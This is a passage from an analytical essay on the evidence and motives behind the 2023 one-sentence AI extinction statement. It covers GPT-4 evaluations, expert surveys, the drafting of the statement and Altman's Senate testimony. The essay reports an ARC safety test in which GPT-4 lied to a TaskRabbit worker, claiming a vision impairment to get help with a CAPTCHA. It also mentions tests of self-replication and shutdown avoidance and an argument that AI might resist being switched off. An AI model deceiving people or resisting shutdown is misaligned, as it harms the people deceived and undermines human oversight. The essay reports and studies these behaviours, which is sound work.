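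The bar exam figure was also too high, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten lawyers. A reanalysis by Martinez, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes, compared GPT-4 with more representative groups of people. GPT-4 scored at the 68th percentile of those who sat the exam in July. Among qualified attorneys, it scored slightly below the median overall and at only the 15th percentile on the written parts. This was still a large improvement over GPT-3.5.

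Some outsiders had expected the improvement. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 had answered 50.3 percent of questions correctly on a practice version of the exam's multiple-choice part, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The paper predicted that a language model would pass that part in the near future. OpenAI had finished training one that could, GPT-4, four months earlier, in August. The August version had not yet had the later training that makes GPT-4 a helpful assistant, but it could probably have passed too, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after that training.

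### Predicting the next model

For anyone trying to forecast AI, OpenAI's ability to predict GPT-4's performance may have mattered more than the exams. The company used a formula of this kind:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the computing power used to train it. Researchers estimate the constants a, b and c from smaller models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The constant c is the error that would remain however large the model became.

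Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss very accurately by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing power.

A company that can forecast a model's loss knows something about the model before paying to train it. But loss isn't the same as ability, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse on one reasoning task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training data and computing power secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders couldn't make the same forecasts.

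Anthropic relied on similar reasoning. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At those rates, power by this measure would grow roughly 6 to 20 times in one year, 30 to 400 times in two years and 180 to 8,000 times in three.

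Even if Amodei's inputs were right, this range is very wide, and it doesn't show which abilities the extra computing power would produce. The argument was also old, since Amodei had helped document the trend at OpenAI in 2018. By 2023 the forecast was coming true, which would have made him more confident in it but gave him no new reason to think that AI would be deadly.

### Microsoft's "sparks"

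Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had early access to GPT-4. In late March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. To find out whether GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it was unlikely to have memorised, they gave it unusual tasks from mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. For example, they asked it to write code that drew a unicorn, although the version they tested had been trained only on text.

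"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made it more respectable to say that AGI might be close, because the claim now came from researchers at Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, but the paper was weaker as evidence. Bubeck and his colleagues admitted that their approach was partly subjective and informal, and they described serious failures, especially in planning ahead. Other scientists couldn't repeat the experiments on the same early version of GPT-4. Microsoft also had a large financial stake in the model's success. The paper was mainly about how intelligent GPT-4 was, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that AGI would be safe.

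### What the safety testers found

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part. Their results were the closest thing to direct evidence about danger that was public in spring 2023.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI was interested in this because resources help with almost any goal, much as Altman had argued in 2015. ARC found the model ineffective at these tasks, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet replicate on its own.

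In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This showed that a model could deceive a person to complete a task the testers had set, but not that GPT-4 had any goal of its own.

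ARC's result also offered limited reassurance, because ARC did not test the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and could not train the model further for these tasks. OpenAI said that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge what the model could do.

Other experts examined whether GPT-4 could help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They found that it could sometimes save hours of research by locating hard-to-find public information, but that its answers were often too vague to use, or contained errors that could set an attacker back. OpenAI published these findings in March, so the extinction statement's signatories could have read about an early form of this danger two months before they signed.

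### Anthropic's biology study

Amodei had more evidence of this kind, most of which the public has never seen. In July he told senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside biosecurity experts. They wanted to find out whether AI models could fill in some of the more difficult steps in causing biological harm, which require specialised expertise and knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks.

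Amodei reported that the models of the time could fill in some of the missing pieces, but "incompletely and unreliably". He called this the first sign of a risk. He warned that if progress continued at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

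The study ended around July, so it must have begun in about January, and Amodei had probably seen early results when he signed the extinction statement. Other developers were interested in the same problem. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), Casagrande told a Senate forum that his biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with the developers of leading models since February.

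The strength of Anthropic's evidence is hard to judge. Amodei described it only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. His testimony omits the number of steps, the models' success rate and any comparison with people who had only a search engine. This secrecy was reasonable, because a full account might help an attacker. Amodei said that the government officials and private researchers he had briefed all found the results disquieting. This suggests the results had some substance, although those people may have been more easily alarmed than most.

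The extrapolation is the weakest part, because a model that can handle some difficult steps may improve quickly on the rest or get stuck on the ones that matter most. An attacker would also need materials and practical laboratory skills. It was reasonable for a government to prepare for the danger to arrive in two to three years, but Anthropic had not observed the danger itself.

The study also supports a warning of catastrophe much better than a warning of extinction. Amodei distinguished between the two, as he had at the Fortune conference earlier that month. Although he had signed the extinction statement eight weeks earlier, he was cautious with the senators, telling them that the long-term risks, including existential risk, might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real".

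### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The company leaders had worried about AI for years and had products to sell, so their warnings in 2023 are weak evidence that anything new had happened. Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are stronger evidence, because their research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, helped make modern AI possible, and neither had a long record of warning about extinction.

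In an interview published on 1 May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. He had long assumed that computer models would improve by becoming more like the brain. In early 2023 he came to suspect that digital computers already had a better way of learning than the brain, partly because many copies of the same model can learn different things and share what they learn. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking or writing.

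Hinton had also just resigned from Google after about ten years there. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He had changed his mind before he resigned, so his case gives some support to both the explanation that he had new evidence and the explanation that he had felt less free to speak while he worked for a company with a stake in AI.

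Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave a fuller account to the Senate in July. It went roughly like this:

1. He had expected human-level AI to take somewhere between a few decades and a century.
2. Systems such as ChatGPT then became much more capable than he had expected. The methods weren't revolutionary, but combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power worked surprisingly well. A person chatting with ChatGPT could now find it hard to tell that it was a machine.
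3. He therefore shortened his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. Five years worried him most, because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare.
4. AI that reached human level would probably soon surpass it. Here he cited Hinton's argument that digital systems can learn from many sources at once across connected computers, and that people can copy them easily.
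5. An AI's abilities are separate from its goals, and nobody knows how to specify goals without loopholes. A sufficiently capable AI might also resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goal if someone switched it off.
6. He was very uncertain about the most extreme risks, but they were so large that he favoured precaution.

Only the second step was new evidence about AI, and the third followed from it. The fifth was an old argument that Altman had also made in 2015. Bengio's earlier public work on AI's harms had covered discrimination, autonomous weapons and concentration of power. The possibility of losing control of AI became urgent to him once he thought it might happen within years.

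Bengio wrote this account after the extinction statement, and people often remember their reasons as tidier than they were. But he had signed the pause letter in March, so his concern can't have started with the statement. He also said he had spent the previous few months discussing these scenarios with other researchers. He and Hinton were old colleagues who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

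According to Bengio, Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, had also shortened his timeline for powerful AI to between a few years and a couple of decades. Yet LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists his estimate of the risk as effectively zero. He knew the field as well as Hinton and Bengio did but disagreed that powerful AI would be deadly, and nothing that happened in the spring of 2023 settled that disagreement.

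### What thousands of researchers thought

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split between forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and estimates of how dangerous it will be. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August that year, before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated most of its questions in October 2023.

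| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 6 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14 percent | 9 percent |
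| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10 percent | 48 percent | 38 percent |

The first date is for high-level machine intelligence, which the researchers define as the point when machines could do any task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The second is for the full automation of labour, which they define by occupations instead of tasks. Both questions are about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 survey's date for all tasks as 2059, but later corrections to the data moved it by a year.

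Between the two surveys, the expected date for human-level performance moved 13 or 48 years earlier, depending on the question. From 2016 to 2022, the date for all tasks had moved by only one year.

The surveys measured danger by having respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5 percent, and the mean fell.

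Grace and colleagues also asked more directly how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent in both years, and the mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. For a version of the question about humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent both times. There was no clear rise in fear on any of these questions.

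The answers were too inconsistent for the dates to be taken literally. Questions about tasks and occupations should give similar dates, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but in 2023 the two dates were about 70 years apart. People who named a year for a given probability also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 in the 2022 survey, so the shift toward earlier dates is more believable than either date.

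Some of the shift may have been a change of mood. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers moved their dates only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. It would be a little odd for these dates to change so little while the date for AI that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. But researchers already expected most of those tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move.

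The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to limit this problem, and found no sign that it had distorted the results much. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

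The second survey took place more than four months after the extinction statement, so the earlier dates could partly reflect the warnings, along with ChatGPT and GPT-4. We can't use them to show what researchers believed in May. But the same timing makes the answers about danger more informative. Researchers answering anonymously were no more worried about extinction than in the summer before ChatGPT, even though hundreds of well-known people had just warned of it.

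### Near is not the same as deadly

By spring 2023, the labs had a lot of new evidence that powerful AI might be near, but little evidence that it would kill everyone. GPT-4's exam results, OpenAI's accurate predictions and Microsoft's experiments were all evidence of what AI could do. The safety tests looked for dangers, but they found that the model couldn't survive on its own and gave unreliable help with weapons.

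Company leaders could still have had a good reason to warn of extinction, because the risk depends on both how soon human-level AI arrives and how likely it is to be deadly. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI would have a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. If they think it has a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, the risk from AI built in that decade is 1 percent. If they raise the chance of arrival to 60 percent, the risk triples to 3 percent, even though they have learned nothing new about whether AI is deadly. Having less time to prepare might also raise the 5 percent.

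This is the best argument that shared evidence is enough to explain the warnings. Altman and Legg had already said that AI might cause extinction, and Hassabis and Amodei knew the argument well. The new models gave them all a reason to think it was urgent at about the same time. Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, shortened their estimates in the same months and for similar reasons. Thousands of less famous researchers later gave earlier dates too.

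The labs' new evidence can explain why the leaders were worried by spring 2023, but it can't explain why all three endorsed texts about existential threats or extinction within the same week. The evidence had built up over most of a year. Altman had GPT-4 in August 2022, nine months before the statement. Hassabis gave TIME his warning in November, before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was still conducting its biology study in May.

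The new evidence can't explain why people who had all seen it disagreed. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see future AI either as a tool that people could control and switch off or as an agent that might develop its own drive to survive. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Only about 10 percent of the people he contacted replied, and the survey can't show whether learning those ideas makes people worried or worried people seek them out. But it suggests that people's reactions to GPT-4 depended heavily on what they already believed about AI.

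People can also become more worried without any new facts about AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The typical estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to 70 percent. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, so the results can't be generalized to other people. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. Hearing the arguments in 2023 therefore probably affected politicians and journalists more than it affected Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had known the arguments for years.

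The 2022 survey was anonymous and predated ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of 2023. Nearly half of the researchers who answered it gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Many people in AI evidently didn't need the evidence of spring 2023 to believe that extinction was a serious possibility, though few of them had said so under their own names.

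## How was the one-sentence extinction statement written and signed?

The organisers of the extinction statement wanted more of these people to speak under their own names. In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. CAIS hoped a succinct statement would "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each would know about the others and know that the others knew too.

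### One sentence instead of a letter

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at the University of Cambridge. He told a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 2 February 2026 that he had "initiated" the statement. CAIS also credits him with proposing a single sentence instead of a longer letter, so that more people could agree on it.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) seems to have chosen the words itself. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from the week after the release, describes the statement as "written by the Center for AI Safety" but doesn't name the person who drafted it. Krueger gave his account nearly three years later and misdated ChatGPT's release to 2023 instead of November 2022. His claim is still believable, because CAIS had no obvious reason to credit an outsider who didn't deserve it.

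Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the statement was so short because he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI in general but disagreed about the particular risks or about what to do. He thought a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he also feared that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

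Adding details to a statement can greatly reduce the number of people willing to sign it. Suppose 350 people would sign a one-sentence statement, and each further claim puts off a fifth of those who remain. After four more claims, about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or roughly 143 people, would still sign. If CAIS had added a probability, a date, a cause and a remedy, it could easily have lost a larger share of signatories, because AI experts disagree strongly about all four.

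### From Hinton to the labs

CAIS first shared the statement with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Roose reported. It then reached several major labs, where some employees signed. Roose doesn't say who brought it into each lab, or when Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei first saw it.

The order probably helped, because someone at a lab who might have hesitated over a text from a small nonprofit could take it more seriously if Hinton was involved. Krueger had also studied under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, so the organisers already had ties to the field's most respected scientists.

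Many senior staff at the labs signed along with their chief executives. By 2024 the list included OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as well as several co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. CAIS sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It put Hassabis and Dario Amodei in the first group, and Altman and the musician Grimes in the second.

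The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). To sign later, people filled in a form on the website with their name, title, affiliation and work email address. CAIS then sent them a verification email and warned that there might be a short delay before it added their names.

The delay annoyed at least one supporter. Commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong post announcing the release, he complained that CAIS seemed to have published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement. Someone helping the organisers replied that they had added names since the launch and were checking others as fast as they could. These checks make it unlikely that any of the prominent names were fake, but confirming by email that someone signed doesn't show what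 they thought they were signing.

### Why the chiefs had stayed off the pause letter

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all declined to sign the pause letter two months earlier. The two texts asked for very different things.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Future of Life Institute | CAIS |
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
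| Who would have to act | AI labs | Not specified |
| Signatures at first | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Chiefs of the three frontier labs | None | All three |

A lab chief who signed the pause letter would have been asking his own company to stop its most important work. If he carried on anyway, anyone could have called him a hypocrite. If he stopped, competitors who hadn't signed could have overtaken him. The extinction statement did not require any of the three companies to change its plans.

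The company leaders also objected to the pause itself. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that he agreed with parts of the letter, but that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He also complained that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He objected more to the letter's design than to the idea of slowing down, and by 22 May he was suggesting a limit on how much the best systems could improve each year.

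Hassabis had a more fundamental objection to a six-month moratorium. He told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026) about him and DeepMind, that it wouldn't help. The signatories might stop, he said, but a pause would have to cover the whole world, including China, and he didn't see who would monitor it.

He thought a much longer pause could make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during it, so after ten years a talented programmer might be able to build at home what only a few companies could build in 2023. The race would then have far more competitors. In 2023 there were "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other", which gave him some hope that they could coordinate.

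This is a serious argument, although it assumes that governments would restrict AI research and leave the hardware alone. It also suited him, since he was running one of the few leading companies. But it explains how he could reject the pause letter and sign the extinction statement without contradicting himself, because he could believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that particular pause would fail.

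Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone by default, didn't sign the pause letter. Mallaby writes that he thought it asked for far too little, because he believed only a government ban on frontier development could save humanity. He did sign the extinction statement. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, he called it "a tent large enough to include me", explaining that it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AGI to kill everyone.

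### What the 22 words leave out

The statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can sign it as sincerely as Yudkowsky can. A 1 percent chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and most people would agree that a danger of that size deserves global attention. We can therefore infer from a signature that the signer thinks the risk is large enough to matter, but not whether they think extinction is likely.

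The statement also gives no date, so it suited both people who expected AGI within a few years and people who thought it was far off. Nor does it say how AI might cause extinction. In their other statements that year, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote mainly about superintelligence, while Amodei warned the Senate about people using AI to make biological weapons. One commenter on LessWrong wondered what the signatories meant by "risk of extinction", since public discussion of it ranged from deepfakes to engineered pathogens, and doubted that they all agreed.

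Michigan Public (2023) reports that Scott Niekum, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, talked about threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben told Fortune that he signed because he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

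Finally, the statement doesn't specify a remedy. "Mitigating" could mean paying for more research, licensing the largest models or banning them. It also doesn't specify who should be responsible, as DW pointed out. This bothered Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google after a dispute with the company and now ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She told Fast Company that some of the signatories were among the few people with the power to stop or redirect the work, and compared them to a US president asking somebody to please issue an executive order.

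Fortune called the statement's lack of detail "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei. It probably made signing easier, but it can't have been essential for Altman, who had published a fairly detailed plan for international inspections eight days earlier. Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies, so he seems to have treated agreement on the problem as a first step.

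### Signing without believing it

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement but then wrote in a blog post of 1 June 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had been thinking of the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and regarded all three as risks to take seriously without panicking. Spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

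Schneier's mistake is understandable. Most people who worry about pandemics or nuclear war don't expect either one to kill everyone, so a reader who focuses on the comparison can come away with a much milder claim. The press coverage surprised him, but CAIS had encouraged the stronger reading by heading its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That headline described the size of the risk, whereas the signatories had agreed only on how much priority it deserved.

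Mustafa Suleyman is a more important case because he led an AI company himself. He co-founded DeepMind and by 2023 ran Inflection AI. He is on the list of signatories, yet in September 2023 he called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues such as privacy, bias and facial recognition (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*).

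It is hard to reconcile "global priority" with "distraction". Suleyman may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have thought the risk was real but that people were talking about it too much. The second reading has some support, because in the same interview he wanted to limit AI's ability to improve itself, which people who think runaway AI is impossible don't usually ask for. He suggested that self-improvement might need a licence, as handling anthrax does.

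These two awkward cases show that a signature alone is weak evidence of belief, even for a sentence this short, though two among more than 350 signatures are too few to show how common such doubts were. What the three company leaders said separately is better evidence of their views.

### Hassabis's reasons

Hassabis explained his signature at greater length than many other signatories. On 10 July 2023, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, asked him on his podcast Decoder how he could sign such a warning while competing to win the market (Patel, 2023, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*). Hassabis called it "a creative tension" and said Google wanted to be both bold and responsible.

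He then said that signing was "just to point out" something people should consider as AI gets closer to AGI, but he broke off before naming the danger. "I don't think it's likely", he said, and he didn't know the timescale. He said AI was nowhere near that point, and the question wasn't about existing systems or even those of the next few years. But the technology was accelerating, and he wanted researchers, governments and the public to use the next five or ten years to prepare instead of waiting until the danger was close.

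This is much milder than the headlines of 30 May, but it is consistent with the statement, because a person can give high priority to something unlikely if it would be bad enough. It also fits his comment earlier in the interview that he wouldn't be surprised if something like AGI arrived within the next decade. If preparing takes several years, a danger ten years away is already worth working on.

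He also used a comparison with climate change in the Guardian that October to argue for preparing early, without committing to a probability.

He gave Mallaby a fuller and rather different account. He had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence acknowledging AI's potential benefits. He signed anyway because he wanted "credible people" to contradict the claim that AI carried no risk. He was thinking of Yann LeCun, whose confidence he found "pretty crazy given the uncertainties", and of people in Silicon Valley who had moved to AI from cryptocurrency. He said the statement wouldn't have been necessary without such people.

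Afterwards, if anyone cited LeCun to argue that there was nothing to discuss, Hassabis could reply that he, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all disagreed. He said people needed that reply to have a conversation that included governments.

The book came out almost three years after the statement, so Hassabis may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were. He also told Mallaby that he suspected the risk was significant, which sounds more worried than "I don't think it's likely". His view may have changed in between, or he may have meant that an unlikely outcome can still be a significant risk. His wish for an extra sentence still suggests that he had little or no part in writing the statement, and that CAIS had more or less settled the text by the time he signed.

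Neither explanation relies on a particular model or test result. In July he mentioned the speed of progress, which fits the idea that shared evidence had made an old worry more urgent. But when he explained to Mallaby why he signed the statement, he talked about winning an argument over whether the risk was a respectable subject, and for that purpose it mattered a great deal who else signed.

### Was it a "coming-out"?

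Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed concerns only in private. He said many people would privately admit to being worried, contrary to the belief that there were just "a handful of doomers".

If Hendrycks was right, this would be strong evidence that the leaders were disclosing their own views rather than imitating others. But he organised the statement and had an interest in making it sound momentous. He also didn't tell Roose which leaders he meant.

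Krueger's testimony supports part of the claim. He told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in the field extinction risk was "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. He isn't an independent witness, since the statement was his idea, and he was describing researchers, who have less power than the people who run companies. The taboo also didn't silence everyone, since he said he had talked about the risk at every chance for over a decade.

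The anonymous 2022 survey is better evidence about researchers, because nobody designed it to promote the statement. Its results support Hendrycks's claim about how common private worry was.

For the company leaders, the answer depends on the person:

- Hassabis fits the description best, since he had pressed the extinction argument on Elon Musk in private but had been much vaguer in public.
- Amodei fits it partly, because his company had already warned publicly of catastrophe, though not of extinction.
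- Altman hardly fits it at all, given his blog post of 2015.

So "coming-out" fairly describes many researchers and probably Hassabis, but not the three chiefs as a group. Some supporters used even stronger language. On the day of the release, a LessWrong commenter wrote that the top 350 people had "come clean" all at once, and that none of them could now deny having said AI could cause extinction. The commenter later added that this might not be true. Schneier disowned the claim two days after the release.

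### One date for more than 350 decisions

The three chiefs' warnings came on the same day because they signed the same statement. If each had chosen a day in 2023 at random, the chance of all three choosing the same one would have been 1/365 × 1/365, or about 1 in 133,000. A coincidence that unlikely would have needed an explanation, such as dramatic new evidence or a secret agreement.

CAIS, not the three chiefs, chose the date. It collected the names privately and published them together on 30 May, when it knew politicians would be discussing AI. The chiefs' names would have appeared together whether GPT-4 had frightened them, they had been waiting for others to join them, or they had simply agreed when asked. The shared date therefore can't help us choose between these explanations.

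The signers may not have decided independently either. The organisers approached well-known scientists first and had good reason to mention their names when approaching others. Later signers could have been responding to those names as much as to the statement's wording. For both reasons, any timeline of the warnings should count the statement as one event, however many people signed it.

Each of the three had agreed to the sentence by 30 May, and the complaint on LessWrong suggests CAIS had put together the first list at least a day earlier. CAIS published each person's name and position but not the date they signed, so we can't tell whether Altman signed before or after his Senate testimony on 16 May.

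It also matters whether the chiefs signed before or after they met Rishi Sunak at Downing Street on 24 May. If they had already signed, they risked little more by agreeing to the phrase "existential threats" in a joint text with him. If they signed afterwards, his willingness to use that phrase may have made it easier for them to accept the stronger word "extinction".

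## What did the leaders tell the US Senate?

Two weeks before CAIS published the extinction statement, Sam Altman had an easy opening to warn senators of extinction on his own, but he gave a forecast about jobs instead. On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, had read him a sentence he wrote in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

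The exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of a hearing that lasted almost three hours. Altman testified under oath alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising the AI of the time as unreliable.

### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal suggested an answer before asking his question. After reading the sentence, he told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared that concern.

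Altman talked only about jobs. He thought GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely and that better ones would replace them. He urged the senators to see GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". The 2015 post was about extinction, but Altman didn't correct Blumenthal's reading of it.

At the end of his own answer about employment, Marcus said he doubted that jobs were Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal asked Altman if he cared to respond.

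Altman then said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He thought this could happen in many ways, and said it was why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI. He went on to make his much-quoted remark that the technology "can go quite wrong". He didn't describe how the harm could happen, and Blumenthal moved on.

Altman had passed up two chances within a few minutes, the second after another witness had pointed out what he had left out. He clearly still believed in the danger, since he had said "lights out for all of us" in January and would publish OpenAI's post about existential risk on 22 May, six days after the hearing. He may have feared sounding ridiculous in front of senators, or thought talk of extinction would distract them from the rules he wanted. But he can't have been waiting for the chiefs of competing labs to speak first, because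 he wrote the May post with only two OpenAI colleagues.

### "Kill all of us"

Senator John Kennedy raised the subject of human extinction on 16 May, although the words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the spoken record. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us", and then to propose, in plain English, two or three reforms.

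Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. He said the tests should focus on Kennedy's scenario, and gave the example of checking whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". The Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 for a similar ability.

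This was the closest Altman came to discussing extinction. He was willing to design a policy for it, but left the senator to name it. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because developers were heading towards AGI, not because of what existing models could do. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the rules, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

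Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, admitting that an international body for AI might sound naive. Six days later, OpenAI asked for much the same thing in a post and gave existential risk as a reason. Altman had become more explicit about why he wanted the policy than he had been at the hearing.

Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months. Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in that time. He expected that developers would someday find something they didn't understand and would need to stop, but he had seen nothing yet that made training the next model seem too dangerous. His answer fits poorly with the idea that alarming new evidence prompted his warnings that month. It fits better with the milder idea that progress up to GPT-4 had convinced him that dangerous systems were closer, but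 not that the next one would be dangerous.

The senators spent most of their time on elections, copyright, privacy, children and whether people could sue AI companies. Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", although he didn't think AI had reached that point. Altman thought the focus on current risks had been appropriate, but he also wanted people to discuss more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

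Blumenthal replied that he had talked to Altman privately and knew he cared "deeply and intensely", but he didn't reveal what Altman had told him. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, added that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person in a way that didn't come across on television. Marcus had little reason to flatter Altman, since he had signed the pause letter and had just told the senators that OpenAI was largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman's manner is still only weak evidence against the theory that he was pretending to be afraid.

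### Altman's written answers in June

Senators often send witnesses further questions after a hearing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered ten of them on 22 June, more than three weeks after the extinction statement. In these answers, which are in the same official volume, he didn't mention extinction, existential risk or the statement he had signed.

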